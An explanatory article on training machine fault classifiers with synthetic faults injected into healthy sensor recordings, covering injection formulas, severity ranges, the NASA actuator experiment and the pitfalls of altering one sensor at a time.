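# Training Fault Classifiers on Synthetic Faults Injected into Sensor Data

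## Why are classifiers trained on faults that never happened?

Fault diagnosis uses a machine's sensor measurements to work out whether something is going wrong with the machine, and what. Much of it now relies on classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new measurements into categories such as "healthy" or "worn bearing". A classifier needs examples of every category, but there are hardly any examples of failure for machines whose failures are dangerous or expensive, so engineers often create them through fault injection. They alter recordings of a healthy machine using rules written by experts, then train the classifier on the altered copies as if the faults had happened.

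The metro in Porto, Portugal, shows how scarce recorded faults can be. Its trains have an air production unit on the roof, a compressor that supplies the brakes, the suspension and other systems. Sensors log the air pressure at several points, the oil temperature and the motor current. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MetroPT-3 Dataset* (2023) contains 1,516,948 readings taken at ten-second intervals from February to August 2020, or about 4,200 hours. The company's failure reports for that period list four failures, all of them air leaks. Together they cover 87.5 hours, about 2 percent of the record, and one leak in June accounts for 52.5 of those hours. *The MetroPT dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a later record from the same kind of unit, with nearly eleven million readings and three failures, which were an oil leak and two air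 leaks. One of the air leaks lasted half an hour.

That compressor fails often by industrial standards. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) counted 249 failures during operation among the normally running motor-driven pumps of US nuclear power plants between 1998 and 2022. The pumps ran for 88 million hours, which makes one failure for every 40 years of running. In 2020 they ran for 3.5 million hours without any. The count includes only outright failures, not worn pumps that kept running. An operator with ten such pumps would wait about four years for a single failure, which would provide one example of one kind of fault.

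Machines this reliable leave a classifier little to learn from, and Khorasgani, Farahat and Gupta (2021) point out in *Data-driven Residual Generation for Early Fault Detection with Limited Data* that fault records become scarcer as a system becomes more reliable. Maintenance reduces them further. Technicians replace a bearing on schedule or at the first odd noise, so its recording ends while it still works. Operators also won't run a machine until it breaks just to record the failure. The Porto unit has no backup, so a failure takes the train out of service, and the oil leak severely damaged the compressor. Netsch, Schöpe and colleagues (2024) write in *DeepFMEA* that the shortage is worst for high-risk failures, which are the ones operators most want to recognise.

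Failures that do occur often come without a usable label. Wang, Taal and Fink (2021), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge with Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Fault Diagnosis*, note that even experts can find it hard to say which fault is emerging and when it began. The report of the first Porto leak lists it as lasting from midnight to 23:59 on 18 April, which looks more like a date someone filled in than times anyone observed.

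### What the classifier takes in and puts out

A classifier of this kind takes as input a window, which is a short stretch of the recording. A ten-minute window of the 2020 Porto record contains 60 readings from each of 15 signals, or 900 numbers. During training, each window has a label that gives its category. After training, the classifier scores an unlabelled window for each category and picks the category with the highest score. *Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (Ali, Khizhik and colleagues, 2025) uses one-second windows of the current in an electric motor and three categories: normal, a short circuit between turns of the winding, and a broken rotor bar. Since a fault may not show in every second, each recording is assigned the category that the classifier picks most often for its windows.

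Training adjusts the classifier to minimize its average error over all the windows. If 2 percent of the windows are faulty, a program that always returns "healthy" is right 98 percent of the time. A classifier that has learned the true probabilities and picks the more likely label will label a window faulty only if its readings are more than 49 times as common in faulty operation as in healthy operation, because healthy windows outnumber faulty ones by 98 to 2. Readings from a large leak easily meet this threshold, but those from a small leak do not, because the same pressures also occur on an ordinary busy day. This problem is called class imbalance, and it is why Lazanas and Kampouropoulos (2026), in *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption*, warn that high accuracy can hide poor performance on the failures.

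Standard remedies include weighting each error on a faulty window more heavily (49 times, in this example), discarding healthy windows until the two classes are the same size, and creating extra faulty windows by interpolating between existing ones. Each has drawbacks. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, notes that discarding healthy data can lose valuable samples, and that weighting can bias the classifier and make its scores harder to calibrate as probabilities.

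None of these remedies adds a failure to the data, which is the larger difficulty. The 87.5 faulty hours in Porto would yield 525 ten-minute windows, but they come from four incidents, and windows from the same leak resemble one another. Weighting these windows more heavily teaches the classifier more about those four leaks, but it does not help with the oil leak of 2022, because the 2020 record contains no oil leaks.

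### Which part is wrong, and how much the classifier can tell

The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of a system property from its acceptable condition, and a failure as a permanent interruption of the system's ability to do its job. A fault may therefore exist long before any failure, and most diagnostic tools are meant to find it during that time.

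A component fault is damage or malfunction in the machine itself, while a sensor fault is a wrong reading from a sensor on a healthy machine. When a pipe on the compressor leaks, the pressure falls, the motor runs longer to make up the loss, and several readings change together. When a pressure gauge is faulty, it may read half a bar low although the air system is fine. The two faults need different repairs, so mistaking one for the other is expensive. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues report in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* that sensor faults, too, have few recorded instances and are equally difficult to produce on purpose.

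Detection is noticing that something is wrong, isolation is finding where, and diagnosis is naming the kind of fault. For the half-hour leak in Porto, detection would have meant noticing that the air tanks were not filling as usual, isolation would have meant tracing the trouble to the air dryer, and diagnosis would have meant identifying an air leak, which in this case came from a malfunctioning pilot valve. Usage varies between authors, and the textbook *Fault Diagnosis in Information-Poor Systems* calls the whole sequence diagnosis. The distinction matters because the methods for dealing with the shortage of failures do not all reach the same stage.

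### Five ways round the shortage

Monitoring for departures from normal needs only healthy data. A model learns how the readings relate to each other in ordinary operation, predicts what each sensor should show, and raises an alarm when the residual, the difference between prediction and reading, grows too large. For an electrical resistor, the model is Ohm's law, and something has changed if voltage divided by current no longer gives the nominal resistance. The method can catch a fault that nobody foresaw, and Khorasgani and colleagues consider it more practical than classification because it needs no fault data. It is weaker at identifying which fault has occurred, because all faults disturb the output of a single model of the whole system. Khorasgani and colleagues get further by building many small models on a few sensors each, but someone still has to work out which fault a pattern of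 alarms indicates. Ali and colleagues add that methods trained only on healthy data often miss subtle or early defects.

Engineers can damage a test machine on purpose, creating a "seeded fault" that has real physics and a certain label. *Leveraging systems' non-linearity to tackle the scarcity of data* (2026) used a full-size railway pantograph, the arm that collects current from the overhead line, in three states: undamaged, with a faulty bolted connection and with a faulty damper. The resulting classifier was correct in 97.6 percent of test conditions, and when it was wrong, it tended to classify the bolt damage as healthy. This method requires a machine that can be damaged, and companies rarely allow destructive tests on expensive equipment. Accelerated ageing, which wears a system out quickly under high stress, is also very costly for complex systems. Researchers can also seed only the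 faults they think of, in a few sizes, on the one or two machines their laboratory owns.

A third group of engineers models the machine with equations and simulates faults in it. Kahlen, Muhlbeier and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data*, did this for a high-voltage disconnector, a large switch that has 0.29 major failures per hundred years. They fitted an electromechanical model to measurements of a healthy switch, then pushed parameters such as the friction in the motor outside their healthy range. The method needs a good model and healthy measurements to fit it to. It can produce only faults that correspond to a parameter of the model, and Kahlen and colleagues state that it cannot simulate a drastic fault that changes the equipment's behaviour completely. Wang and colleagues also object that simulations of a bearing usually leave out the machinery around it, whose vibration reaches the same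 sensor.

Learned generators don't need equations. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one neural network produces artificial signals while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the first to produce more realistic signals. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a realistic signal in many small steps. Both have to learn what a fault looks like from recorded faults, which are what is missing. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos trained a separate GAN for each type of failure and obtained better detection than with one GAN for all types or with the standard remedies for imbalance. But their data, from a simulated manufacturing process, held about 340 failures in 10,000 records. Porto's 2020 record has four failures, all air leaks, so a generator trained on them could not produce an oil leak.

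According to *Syn-Diag* (2025), the diversity and fidelity of generated samples remain the bottleneck when real examples are few. One response is to borrow faults from elsewhere. A method in the review *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) uses a GAN to make simulated faults resemble scarce real ones, which worked better than training on the simulated and real data directly. The diffusion model in *Diffusion-RarePHM* uses the 2020 Porto record to learn how a compressor's readings evolve together, and takes its labelled faults from 742,625 observations of turbine engines.

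Rule-based injection starts from healthy recordings and an expert's knowledge of what a given fault does to a signal. Wang and colleagues took vibration recordings of healthy bearings and added the regular pulses that a damaged surface produces as the bearing rolls over it. The altered recordings keep the real operating conditions and the noise of neighbouring machinery. In *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, Dahiya and Gupta (2026) changed the readings of one sensor at a time, for instance by adding an offset or replacing some values with zero. They made 31,500 faulty test groups from 217 healthy measurements of a diesel engine. Whoever alters the data knows which fault was added, so the data needs no separate labelling, and the engineer can choose how balanced the categories are.

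The 31,500 groups are less varied than their number suggests, though, because they reuse the same 217 measurements. They add variety in the faults but hardly any in the engine. The injected faults are also limited to what the rule's author knew. Nothing in the procedure checks the result against a real failure, and Wang and colleagues observe that classifiers trained only on synthetic faults often do poorly on real ones. Injection is therefore easy to start but hard to validate. Still, it is the only one of the five methods that can supply labelled examples of a chosen fault without a failure record, a machine to break or a physical model.

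### Injecting to train and injecting to test

Safety engineers also use the term "fault injection", but they inject faults into a system to see whether it copes, not to train a classifier. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) uses language models to turn the written safety requirements of a car's software into test cases that specify the type and location of the fault, such as a wrong signal from the vehicle speed sensor. *EAST* (2026) uses detailed simulations to do something similar for AI systems that control physical machines. Of 1,600 runs with an injected fault, 699 broke at least one safety requirement, while in 531 the system encountered the intended hazard and stayed within the rules.

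Testing and training may use the same kinds of faults (offsets, drifts, stuck readings), but a test fault only has to be possible, while a training fault has to resemble the real one in the data. If a stuck speed signal makes a car unsafe, engineers learn something from the test even if speed sensors rarely stick in exactly that way. A classifier learns to look for whatever pattern the injection left behind, and if that pattern is wrong, the error stays hidden until the classifier fails to recognise a real fault.

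*Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis* (2026) describes a diagnostic model trained on data from nine kinds of single-sensor fault, injected into a running automotive system in real time. According to the paper, the main drawback of injecting faults into physical equipment is the risk of damaging it. Altering a stored recording avoids this risk.

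## How does an expert's rule become a labelled sensor fault?

Altering a stored recording takes a few lines of code and a handful of decisions. An engineer makes the decisions by hand, or lets a program draw them at random within limits that the engineer has set. The steps are:

1. Choose a window in which the machine and its sensors worked properly.
2. Choose a sensor. Most procedures alter one and leave the others as recorded.
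3. Choose a fault type, such as a constant offset.
4. Choose the onset, which is the reading at which the fault begins.
5. Choose the severity, for instance an offset of 4 °C.
6. Choose the duration, which may run to the end of the window.
7. Apply the formula for that fault to the sensor's readings between the onset and the end of the fault.
8. Store the altered copy with its label, which gives at least the sensor and the fault type.

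Repeating the steps with fresh choices produces as many labelled faults as anyone cares to store.

### The formulas and their physical causes

In the table below, x(t) is the healthy reading at step t, y(t) is the altered reading and a is when the fault starts. Most of the causes come from Balaban and colleagues, who traced how eight kinds of aerospace sensor fail. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) gives the cause of spikes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), which covers cameras, radar and lidar (laser range-finding), gives the cause of stuck readings.

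| Fault | Altered reading | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | y(t) = x(t) + b | A thermocouple works loose from a hot surface and sits cooler than the surface does |
| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + r × (t − a) | Long exposure to heat changes the composition of a thermocouple's metals |
| Gain | y(t) = g × x(t) | An accelerometer's crystal debonds from its base, so less of the stress reaches it and g falls below 1 |
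| Added noise | y(t) = x(t) + e(t), where e(t) is random with mean 0 | Stray magnetic fields disturb a magnetic position sensor |
| Stuck value | y(t) = c, often the last good reading x(a − 1) | A camera's driver software crashes and the system repeats the last image |
| Spike | y(t) = x(t) + m at a single step | A cable detaches and immediately reattaches |
| Dropout | y(t) = 0 at some steps and x(t) at the rest | A lead wire loses contact with an accelerometer's crystal |

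The formulas describe symptoms, and one cause can produce several of them. Corrosion at a thermocouple's junction, where its two metals meet, can cause a bias, a gain error, intermittent readings or complete failure. A bias can also come from a change in the thermocouple's reference temperature or from a deteriorating lead wire. A classifier trained on these labels can detect that a thermocouple reads too high, but a technician still has to find out why. Balaban and colleagues considered only the sensing element. *Benchmark Datasets for Fault Detection and Classification in Sensor Data* also includes software faults, communication problems and use outside the device's operating limits.

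Papers use the same fault names for different calculations, which matters to anyone who combines their data. Balaban and colleagues define a noise fault as a signal consisting of noise alone, whereas Dahiya and Gupta add noise to the true reading. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" for a constant offset across the whole window, which is a bias in the table above. This makes some sense, because a resistance thermometer that drifts by a few degrees a year will seem to have a constant offset in any ten-minute window.

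Gain is the easiest of these terms to misinterpret, because its effect depends on whether the readings were standardised first. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each sensor's mean and divides by its standard deviation before altering the readings. A gain of 1.05 applied to a raw reading of 80.6 °C adds about 4 °C. If the sensor averages 80.2 °C, the same gain applied to the standardised reading adds the equivalent of 0.02 °C.

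### One window, seven faults

Six readings from a temperature sensor illustrate the rules. The drift starts at the first reading, the noise row uses one set of random draws, and the spike adds 15 °C to the fourth reading.

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 80.1 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Bias, +4 °C | 84.1 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| Gain, × 1.05 | 84.105 | 84.42 | 83.79 | 84.21 | 84.63 | 83.895 |
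| Drift, +0.5 °C per step | 80.1 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| Stuck at the third value | 80.1 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Added noise | 80.8 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 79.0 |
| Spike | 80.1 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 95.2 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Dropout | 80.1 | 0 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 0 | 79.9 |

Rounded to one decimal place, the gain row is identical to the bias row. A sensor that logs tenths of a degree would record the same six numbers for both faults, yet the training set would label them differently. No classifier can tell the two faults apart from this window. It would need readings at another temperature, such as 40 °C, where the biased sensor would read 44 and the one with the gain error 42. Dahiya and Gupta give their classifier 20 operating points at a time, from different engine speeds and loads, but gain errors remained hard to diagnose. When their system issued a diagnosis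 for a gain error, it got both the sensor and the fault type right 63.1 percent of the time, against 96.4 percent for offsets.

In the stuck row, every value is normal and only the lack of variation indicates a fault. A healthy sensor on a very steady machine may also repeat the same value, especially if it rounds coarsely. Dropouts are easy to spot only if the data system writes zeros, as in the dropout row. Many live systems instead fill the gap with the last valid reading, which can look much like a stuck sensor. Windmann and colleagues fill gaps this way in their benchmark and point out that their stuck-sensor and missing-data faults overlap as a result.

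### Where the rules and their ranges come from

Recorded faults are the best source of a rule because they show both the shape and size of a fault. Balaban and colleagues searched the literature for recorded faults and pooled the few they found. These came from very different instruments, including air-flow and fuel-flow meters, accelerometers, gyroscopes and some sensors whose type they list as unknown.

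| Fault | Range in the literature | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.2 to 60% of the normal value | 20% |
| Drift | 6 to 75% of the normal value by the end of the drift | 29% |
| Gain below 1 | × 0.3 to × 0.7 | × 0.45 |
| Gain above 1 | × 2.5 to × 4.8 | × 3.28 |
| Noise, peak to peak | 2.5 to 250% of the normal value | 20% |
| Intermittent dropout | 2 to 10 drops | 8 drops |

For a sensor that normally reads 80 °C, the bias range runs from about 1 °C to 48 °C, which gives an engineer a wide choice. The table also has no gains between 0.7 and 2.5. Small gain errors surely happen, but people are less likely to notice and report them, so the published range probably leans towards severe faults. Windmann and colleagues use these figures as a rough guide to scale and recommend recalibrating to the system's own recorded faults, if there are any.

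A second source is the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) that many manufacturers already keep, a table of the ways each part can fail and what follows. Netsch and colleagues turned this kind of table into a database that links each failure to a part of the machine and each signal to the parts it measures, so an engineer can look up which sensors are near a given failure. Where failures are too rare to count, the database holds a failure rate that several experts have agreed on. Experts may also agree on the threshold at which a computed quantity indicates the failure, which Netsch and colleagues describe as a strong assumption. FMEA entries do not usually include a formula. For an entry such as "thermocouple detaches", somebody still has to decide that the sensor will read low, and by how much.

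Physics sometimes determines how large the injected fault should be. To simulate the failure of a fraction f of the elements in a radar antenna, Possenti and colleagues reduced the signal by −20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels, which is about 0.9 decibels for a tenth of the elements and 6 for half of them. Where they had no such formula, they chose the values by judgement and made the effect stronger at each level.

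Language models can now draft part of the choice, as they do for the test cases in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*. A language model first sorts 134 safety requirements into those about sensors and those about actuators (parts that act on the car, such as the brakes). One requirement, for example, is about keeping a safe distance when the speed data are uncertain. For each sensor requirement, the model then marks which of five listed sensors to disturb. GPT-4o, the best of the five models tried, had F1 scores of 88.0 percent on the sorting and 97.5 percent on the marking. F1 scores penalise both wrong and missed answers.

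The team used these cases for testing and did not train a classifier on them. The scores measure how often the model picked the expected sensor. They don't measure whether the fault would look realistic, because a drafted case is only a list of sensors with a 1 beside each one to disturb. The formula comes from a fixed list of eight, and the test engineer decides when the fault begins. The method therefore saves work on the second step of the procedure above, but someone else still has to choose the severity, which is harder to get right.

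Whatever its source, a list of rules limits what the classifier can report. Dahiya and Gupta trained theirs on offsets, gain errors, noise, intermittent zeros and clipping, which caps readings above a limit. They then tested it on two fault types outside that list. The system could withhold a diagnosis, but it gave one of the five fault labels it was trained on to 90.2 percent of the groups with a stuck sensor and to 98.5 percent of those with an offset that varied with engine load.

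### The NASA experiment

Balaban and colleagues, most of whom worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, published the study in 2009, and both Brandt and colleagues and Windmann and colleagues draw on it. It combined physical faults in a machine with sensor faults made by altering the machine's readings arithmetically. The machine was an electromechanical actuator, in which a motor turns a screw and a nut travels along the screw on steel balls. The team created two component faults by blocking one of the channels through which the balls return and by machining flaws into the screw to imitate spalling, the flaking of worn metal. They ran the actuator under eight conditions, combining two motion patterns, two load types and two load levels (roughly 900 and 1,800 pounds).

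The team added four sensor faults to the finished recordings. They gave the nut thermocouple's readings a bias in some copies and a drift in others, applied a gain error to one accelerometer's readings, and replaced another accelerometer's readings with zeros from the moment of failure. To make the faults less regular, they varied the size of the bias with random noise and changed the speed of the drift at random intervals.

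Six faults under eight conditions gave 48 scenarios, each with 90 seconds of healthy running followed by 90 seconds of fault. The team had to install the mechanical damage before a run began, so they took the healthy half from a separate run under the same conditions and joined it to the faulty half.

The classifier was a small neural network with nine inputs, five hidden units and seven outputs, one for healthy operation and one for each fault. Its inputs were summaries of one-second stretches rather than raw readings, such as how far the nut's temperature had strayed from normal and how much each accelerometer's signal varied. Two inputs described the load and motion, because these change the vibration even in a healthy actuator. The team trained the networks on the low-load scenarios and tested them on the high-load ones. They averaged the results of 30 networks for each experiment and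 varied the size of one sensor fault at a time while holding the others fixed.

False alarms, missed faults and confusions between sensor and component faults all stayed at or below 7 percent overall. The weak point was non-identification, in which the network detected a fault but could not tell which one it was. This rate reached 16 percent for the slowest drifts, 18 percent for the smallest biases and 29 percent for gains close to 1. Balaban and colleagues attribute the difficulty with bias partly to the fact that a jammed channel or a damaged screw also heats the nut, so a thermocouple that reads slightly high resembles a nut that is slightly hot.

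Testing at a different load was stricter than shuffling similar windows between the training and test sets. But the same formulas produced the faults in both sets, and all the data came from one actuator design on one test stand. No sensor in the study had failed, either on its own or through deliberate damage. The error rates therefore measure how well the networks recognised the team's formulas at a new load. Balaban and colleagues planned to check the formulas later by tampering with real sensors on a new test stand.

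### Why the severity range matters

The peak at gains close to 1 is expected. A gain of exactly 1 leaves a recording unchanged, so the "faulty" version differs from the healthy one only in its label, and at gains near 1 the two recordings are almost the same.

A simplified version of the temperature example shows how quickly a bias becomes easier to detect as it grows. Suppose the machine's true temperature is known to be 80.2 °C and the sensor's readings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, about the scatter of the six healthy readings above. Half of the windows are healthy and half have the same bias. The best possible classifier averages the six readings and checks whether the average is closer to the healthy level or the biased one. It is right 66 percent of the time for a bias of 0.1 °C, 98 percent of the time for 0.5 °C, and practically always for 4 °C.

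At 0.1 °C the labels are mostly noise. Even the best possible classifier would raise a false alarm on a third of the healthy windows, and training a real one on such examples teaches it to do the same. At 4 °C the task is so easy that the classifier can place its boundary almost anywhere between 80 and 84 °C without making a training error, so it may classify a real bias of 1 °C as healthy. A perfect score on other 4 °C biases would not reveal this. Useful fault sizes for training lie between these extremes and include the smallest fault that matters to the operator, if the sensors can detect it.

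Dahiya and Gupta measured the same effect on their diesel engine. They trained on offsets of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations of each sensor's healthy readings, then varied the size in testing. Depending on the sensor, between 10 and 38 percent of the issued diagnoses were correct at 0.25 standard deviations, and between 98.5 and 100 percent at 3 standard deviations. For intake air temperature, one standard deviation is roughly 9 °C because the readings cover the engine's whole operating range. The smallest and largest of these test offsets were therefore errors of about 2 °C and 28 °C in a sensor whose healthy readings ran from 31 to 70 °C, and an operator might well care about errors in between.

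Some injections leave the data unchanged. A rule that has a one in ten chance of replacing each reading with zero will leave a group of 20 readings untouched about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). Clipping has no effect on a group whose readings all lie below the limit. Of Dahiya and Gupta's 31,500 test groups, 926 contained no altered reading. They left such groups out of the training data for the fault-type classifier, a check that takes little effort and that any injection program could include.

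Severity scales also differ between papers. Brandt and colleagues and Windmann and colleagues both rate severity from 0 to 1, but a constant offset of severity 1 is 3 standard deviations in the first benchmark and 0.75 in the second. Both use the scale to test prediction programs, not to train fault classifiers. Neither scale estimates how far a particular sensor is likely to go wrong. Brandt and colleagues took their figure from the rule of thumb that a reading more than 3 standard deviations from the mean is anomalous, and Windmann and colleagues state that their upper limits are settings for a stress test, not estimates of how large faults are in the field.

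### Toolkits and timing

A fault's onset and duration determine how much of a window is faulty, but they get less attention than its size. *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart home sensors, defines each fault by its starting index and the number of readings it lasts. Windmann and colleagues draw the onset at random but never start a stuck fault at the first reading, because the formula needs an earlier value to repeat. In *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring*, most faults last 5 to 25 successive recordings, and spikes last one.

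Since 2026 the engineering software MATLAB has included functions for this work. MathWorks' *syntheticAnomaly* describes six kinds of anomaly: noise, bias, drift, isolated outliers, a stuck value, and warping, which multiplies the signal by a second curve. Its companion, *injectAnomaly*, writes each anomaly into a separate stretch of ten readings at a random place in a single sensor's recording, and returns a second series that marks the altered readings. The Porto compressor's readings are ten seconds apart, so ten of them last 100 seconds, which would suit a loose connection but not a slow drift. MathWorks offers the functions for checking anomaly detectors without building a simulation. An engineer can also train on the output, but the default sizes and lengths then become assumptions about how sensors fail.

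The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues is more elaborate, with 94 routines for cameras, lidar and radar, most of which have four severity levels from mild to extreme. For example, a timing fault delivers camera images one frame late at the mildest level and eight frames, or 0.8 seconds, late at the extreme level. The program adds faults to runs of consecutive frames and leaves some frames at the beginning and end of the recording clean. It applies at most one routine to each frame, although some routines imitate a combined fault, such as a cracked lens with condensation. Gradual faults, such as an ageing laser, can worsen from mild to extreme. For every frame the program stores the fault, the affected part, the severity and the random seed, so anyone with the clean recording can regenerate the faulty one exactly.

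Possenti and colleagues did not calibrate the four levels against measurements of degraded sensors, so "severe" means only that the effect is stronger than "moderate". They treat results from the toolkit as evidence of how sensitive a system is to faults, and write that any diagnosis program trained on the toolkit's output needs validation on data from real degraded sensors.

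## Why inject a fault into only one sensor?

Most injection rules alter one sensor's readings and leave the rest of the recording unchanged. Dahiya and Gupta made their diesel-engine faults this way. *Typical Sensor Defects Dataset* (2016), a public collection, consists of one healthy recording and twelve altered copies, all with faults in the same temperature sensor. The change is limited to one sensor because sensors that fail independently seldom fail at the same moment, and because the unaltered sensors provide evidence that the altered one is wrong. Both reasons rest on assumptions about the machine that shared wiring or automatic control can violate.

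### Coincidences are rare, shared causes less so

Suppose a machine has ten sensors that fail independently, each with probability 0.001 of being faulty in any given window. The probability that exactly one is faulty is 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹, or about 0.0099. The probability that none is faulty is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99004. That leaves about 0.000045 for two or more, so a single fault is about 220 times as likely as two or more faults.

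Training on combinations would also require many more examples. Seven fault types in ten sensors make 70 single faults. The ten sensors form 45 pairs, and each pair can have 49 combinations of fault types, which makes 2,205 double faults. If every case had the same number of examples, double faults would take up 97 percent of the training set, though they account for fewer than one fault in 200.

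All of this assumes that the sensors fail independently. If the ten sensors share a power supply that fails with probability 0.0005 and corrupts all ten readings, faults in several sensors become about twelve times as common. A single-sensor fault is then only about 18 times as likely as a fault in several sensors. The supply is also half as likely to fail as any particular sensor. An engineer who gives each sensor its own category has little reason to leave the supply out, but a strict rule of injecting faults into one sensor at a time excludes it.

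Even in ordinary equipment, one cause can affect several signals at once. In *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025) injected faults into a simulated electric bicycle, including electromagnetic noise, which reaches every cable in the same area of the controller board. Their software could apply a fault to only one signal, so they generated the noise once and added it to each affected signal. On a self-driving car, fog scatters the light that reaches both the cameras and the lidar. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier tools cover combined faults only marginally. One exception they name is FADE, a testing framework that injects the faults caused by a single environmental condition together.

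*AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a water-quality monitoring dataset, contains 2,368 samples in which injected white noise alters all four sensor channels at once. This would be a reasonable way to simulate interference on a shared cable, but a poor way to simulate one worn-out sensor.

A better rule for such machines is to simulate one cause at a time. The engineer lists the parts that several sensors share, such as a power supply, a connector or a data converter, and records which sensors depend on each. The program then randomly picks either a single sensor and alters its channel, or a shared part and alters every channel that depends on it.

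### What the unaltered sensors contribute

For example, a pump might deliver 100 litres of water a minute at a pressure of 2.0 bar while its motor draws 5.0 amperes. An engineer multiplies the flow readings by 0.8 and leaves the pressure and current readings unchanged. If the pump runs at a fixed speed, a flow meter that reads 20 percent low would produce the same record, because the meter's error does not change the actual flow, pressure or current. The pressure and current readings are still consistent with each other, but neither is consistent with a flow of 80 litres a minute.

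A mismatch between one sensor and the related measurements identifies the faulty sensor. *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection* (2024) shows why a classifier needs this mismatch. In one test, the experimenters added 1 °C to a temperature sensor whose readings ran from 34.7 to 36.7 °C. A healthy reading of 35 °C becomes 36 °C, which is an ordinary value for that sensor, so no limit on the sensor alone would catch the fault. The method predicted the sensor's value with the help of 55 other measurements and compared the prediction with the reading.

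*Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals* (2026) reports a more direct check. The experimenters picked one of twelve sensor channels at random and offset or rescaled its signal. A program then reconstructed all twelve signals. The reconstruction error was markedly larger in the altered channel than in the others, which identified the faulty channel.

The classifier can learn this comparison only if the altered sensor varies from one example to the next. The same sensor is faulty in all twelve altered files of *Typical Sensor Defects Dataset*, so a classifier trained only on them could learn to tell a drift from an offset, but not to find the faulty sensor.

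### Three ways the pump can mislead

The table adds a blocked outlet and an automatic controller to the pump example. The blockage figures are illustrative, but they change in the direction typical of a centrifugal pump. Pressure rises upstream of the blockage, and the motor does less work.

| Situation | Flow reading (L/min) | True flow (L/min) | Pressure (bar) | Current (A) | Flow reading × pressure ÷ current |
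|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 40 |
| Meter reads 20% low, fixed speed | 80 | 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 32 |
| Outlet partly blocked, fixed speed | 80 | 80 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 40 |
| Meter reads 20% low, controller holds the reading at 100 | 100 | 125 | 3.1 | 9.8 | 32 |

The second and third rows have the same flow reading, but a blockage in this pump also changes the pressure and the current. If an engineer lowers only the flow and labels the result "blockage", the training data will contain a record that no blockage can produce. A classifier that learns this pattern will probably report a blockage when the flow meter is bad, and a technician will open a clean pipe. It may also miss real blockages, since their pressure and current differ from those in its training examples.

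In the fourth row, a controller adjusts the pump's speed to keep the flow reading at 100. The meter reports only 80 percent of the flow, so the controller speeds up the pump until the true flow reaches 125. The pressure needed to push water through the same pipe grows roughly with the square of the flow, so it rises to 2.0 × 1.25², or about 3.1 bar. If the current rises in proportion to flow times pressure, it reaches about 9.8 amperes. The faulty meter's reading now looks normal while the readings from the two healthy sensors look wrong, so a classifier trained on the pattern in the second row could easily attribute the fault to the pressure sensor or the motor.

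The ratio in the last column partly solves this problem. It is flow times pressure divided by current, a rough measure of the pump's efficiency, and it drops from 40 to 32 whenever the meter is bad, with or without the controller. A blockage leaves it at 40. A classifier that takes this ratio as an input could therefore recognise the bad meter in the fourth row after training on the second row. The match is exact only because the example assumes constant efficiency. A real pump's efficiency changes with flow, and 125 litres a minute may be outside the range of the healthy recordings.

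Controllers have this effect in other equipment too. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) studies a device that splits water with an electric current. If the control law ignores a fault in the current sensor, the measured current settles at its target but the true current does not. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites work on heating and ventilation systems in which the control loop can mask the signs of a biased temperature sensor or shift them to other signals.

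### Faults that stay in the record and faults that spread

Tao, Huang and Xiao (2026) formally define this distinction in *MATERO-RCA*. A fault has an observation-only effect if it changes only the recorded values of one signal. It has a physical-propagation effect if a real change in one quantity affects others through the machine's normal workings. The pump's bad meter has an observation-only effect at fixed speed and a physical-propagation effect under the controller, so the engineer has to know what uses the reading, as well as the name of the fault, to tell which effect it has.

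Tao and colleagues wrote a program that traces an alarm back to the signals that started it. The program allows each suspected signal to have either an effect that propagates physically or an observation-only effect. On average across five groups of test data, it found exactly the right set of signals in 94.3 percent of events. The figure fell to 89.6 percent without observation-only effects and to 67.8 percent without physical propagation. Four of the five groups were simulated, and the fifth combined recordings of normal industrial operation with anomalies from a test rig. Seven of the program's nine errors came from events in which the machine responded in ways that were absent from the normal training data. Feedback can push a machine into such states, as in the example of the pump at 125 litres a minute.

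*The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* (Pill, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of LUMEN, a rocket engine from the German Aerospace Center. The engine's valves follow preset commands and do not react to measurements, so a faulty sensor does not change how the engine runs. The simulator imitates a sensor fault by multiplying a measurement by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The fault can still change other values in the record, because rocket engines do not carry flow meters and the simulator calculates the flows from other measurements. An engineer who altered a pressure in a stored LUMEN recording would have to recalculate those flows.

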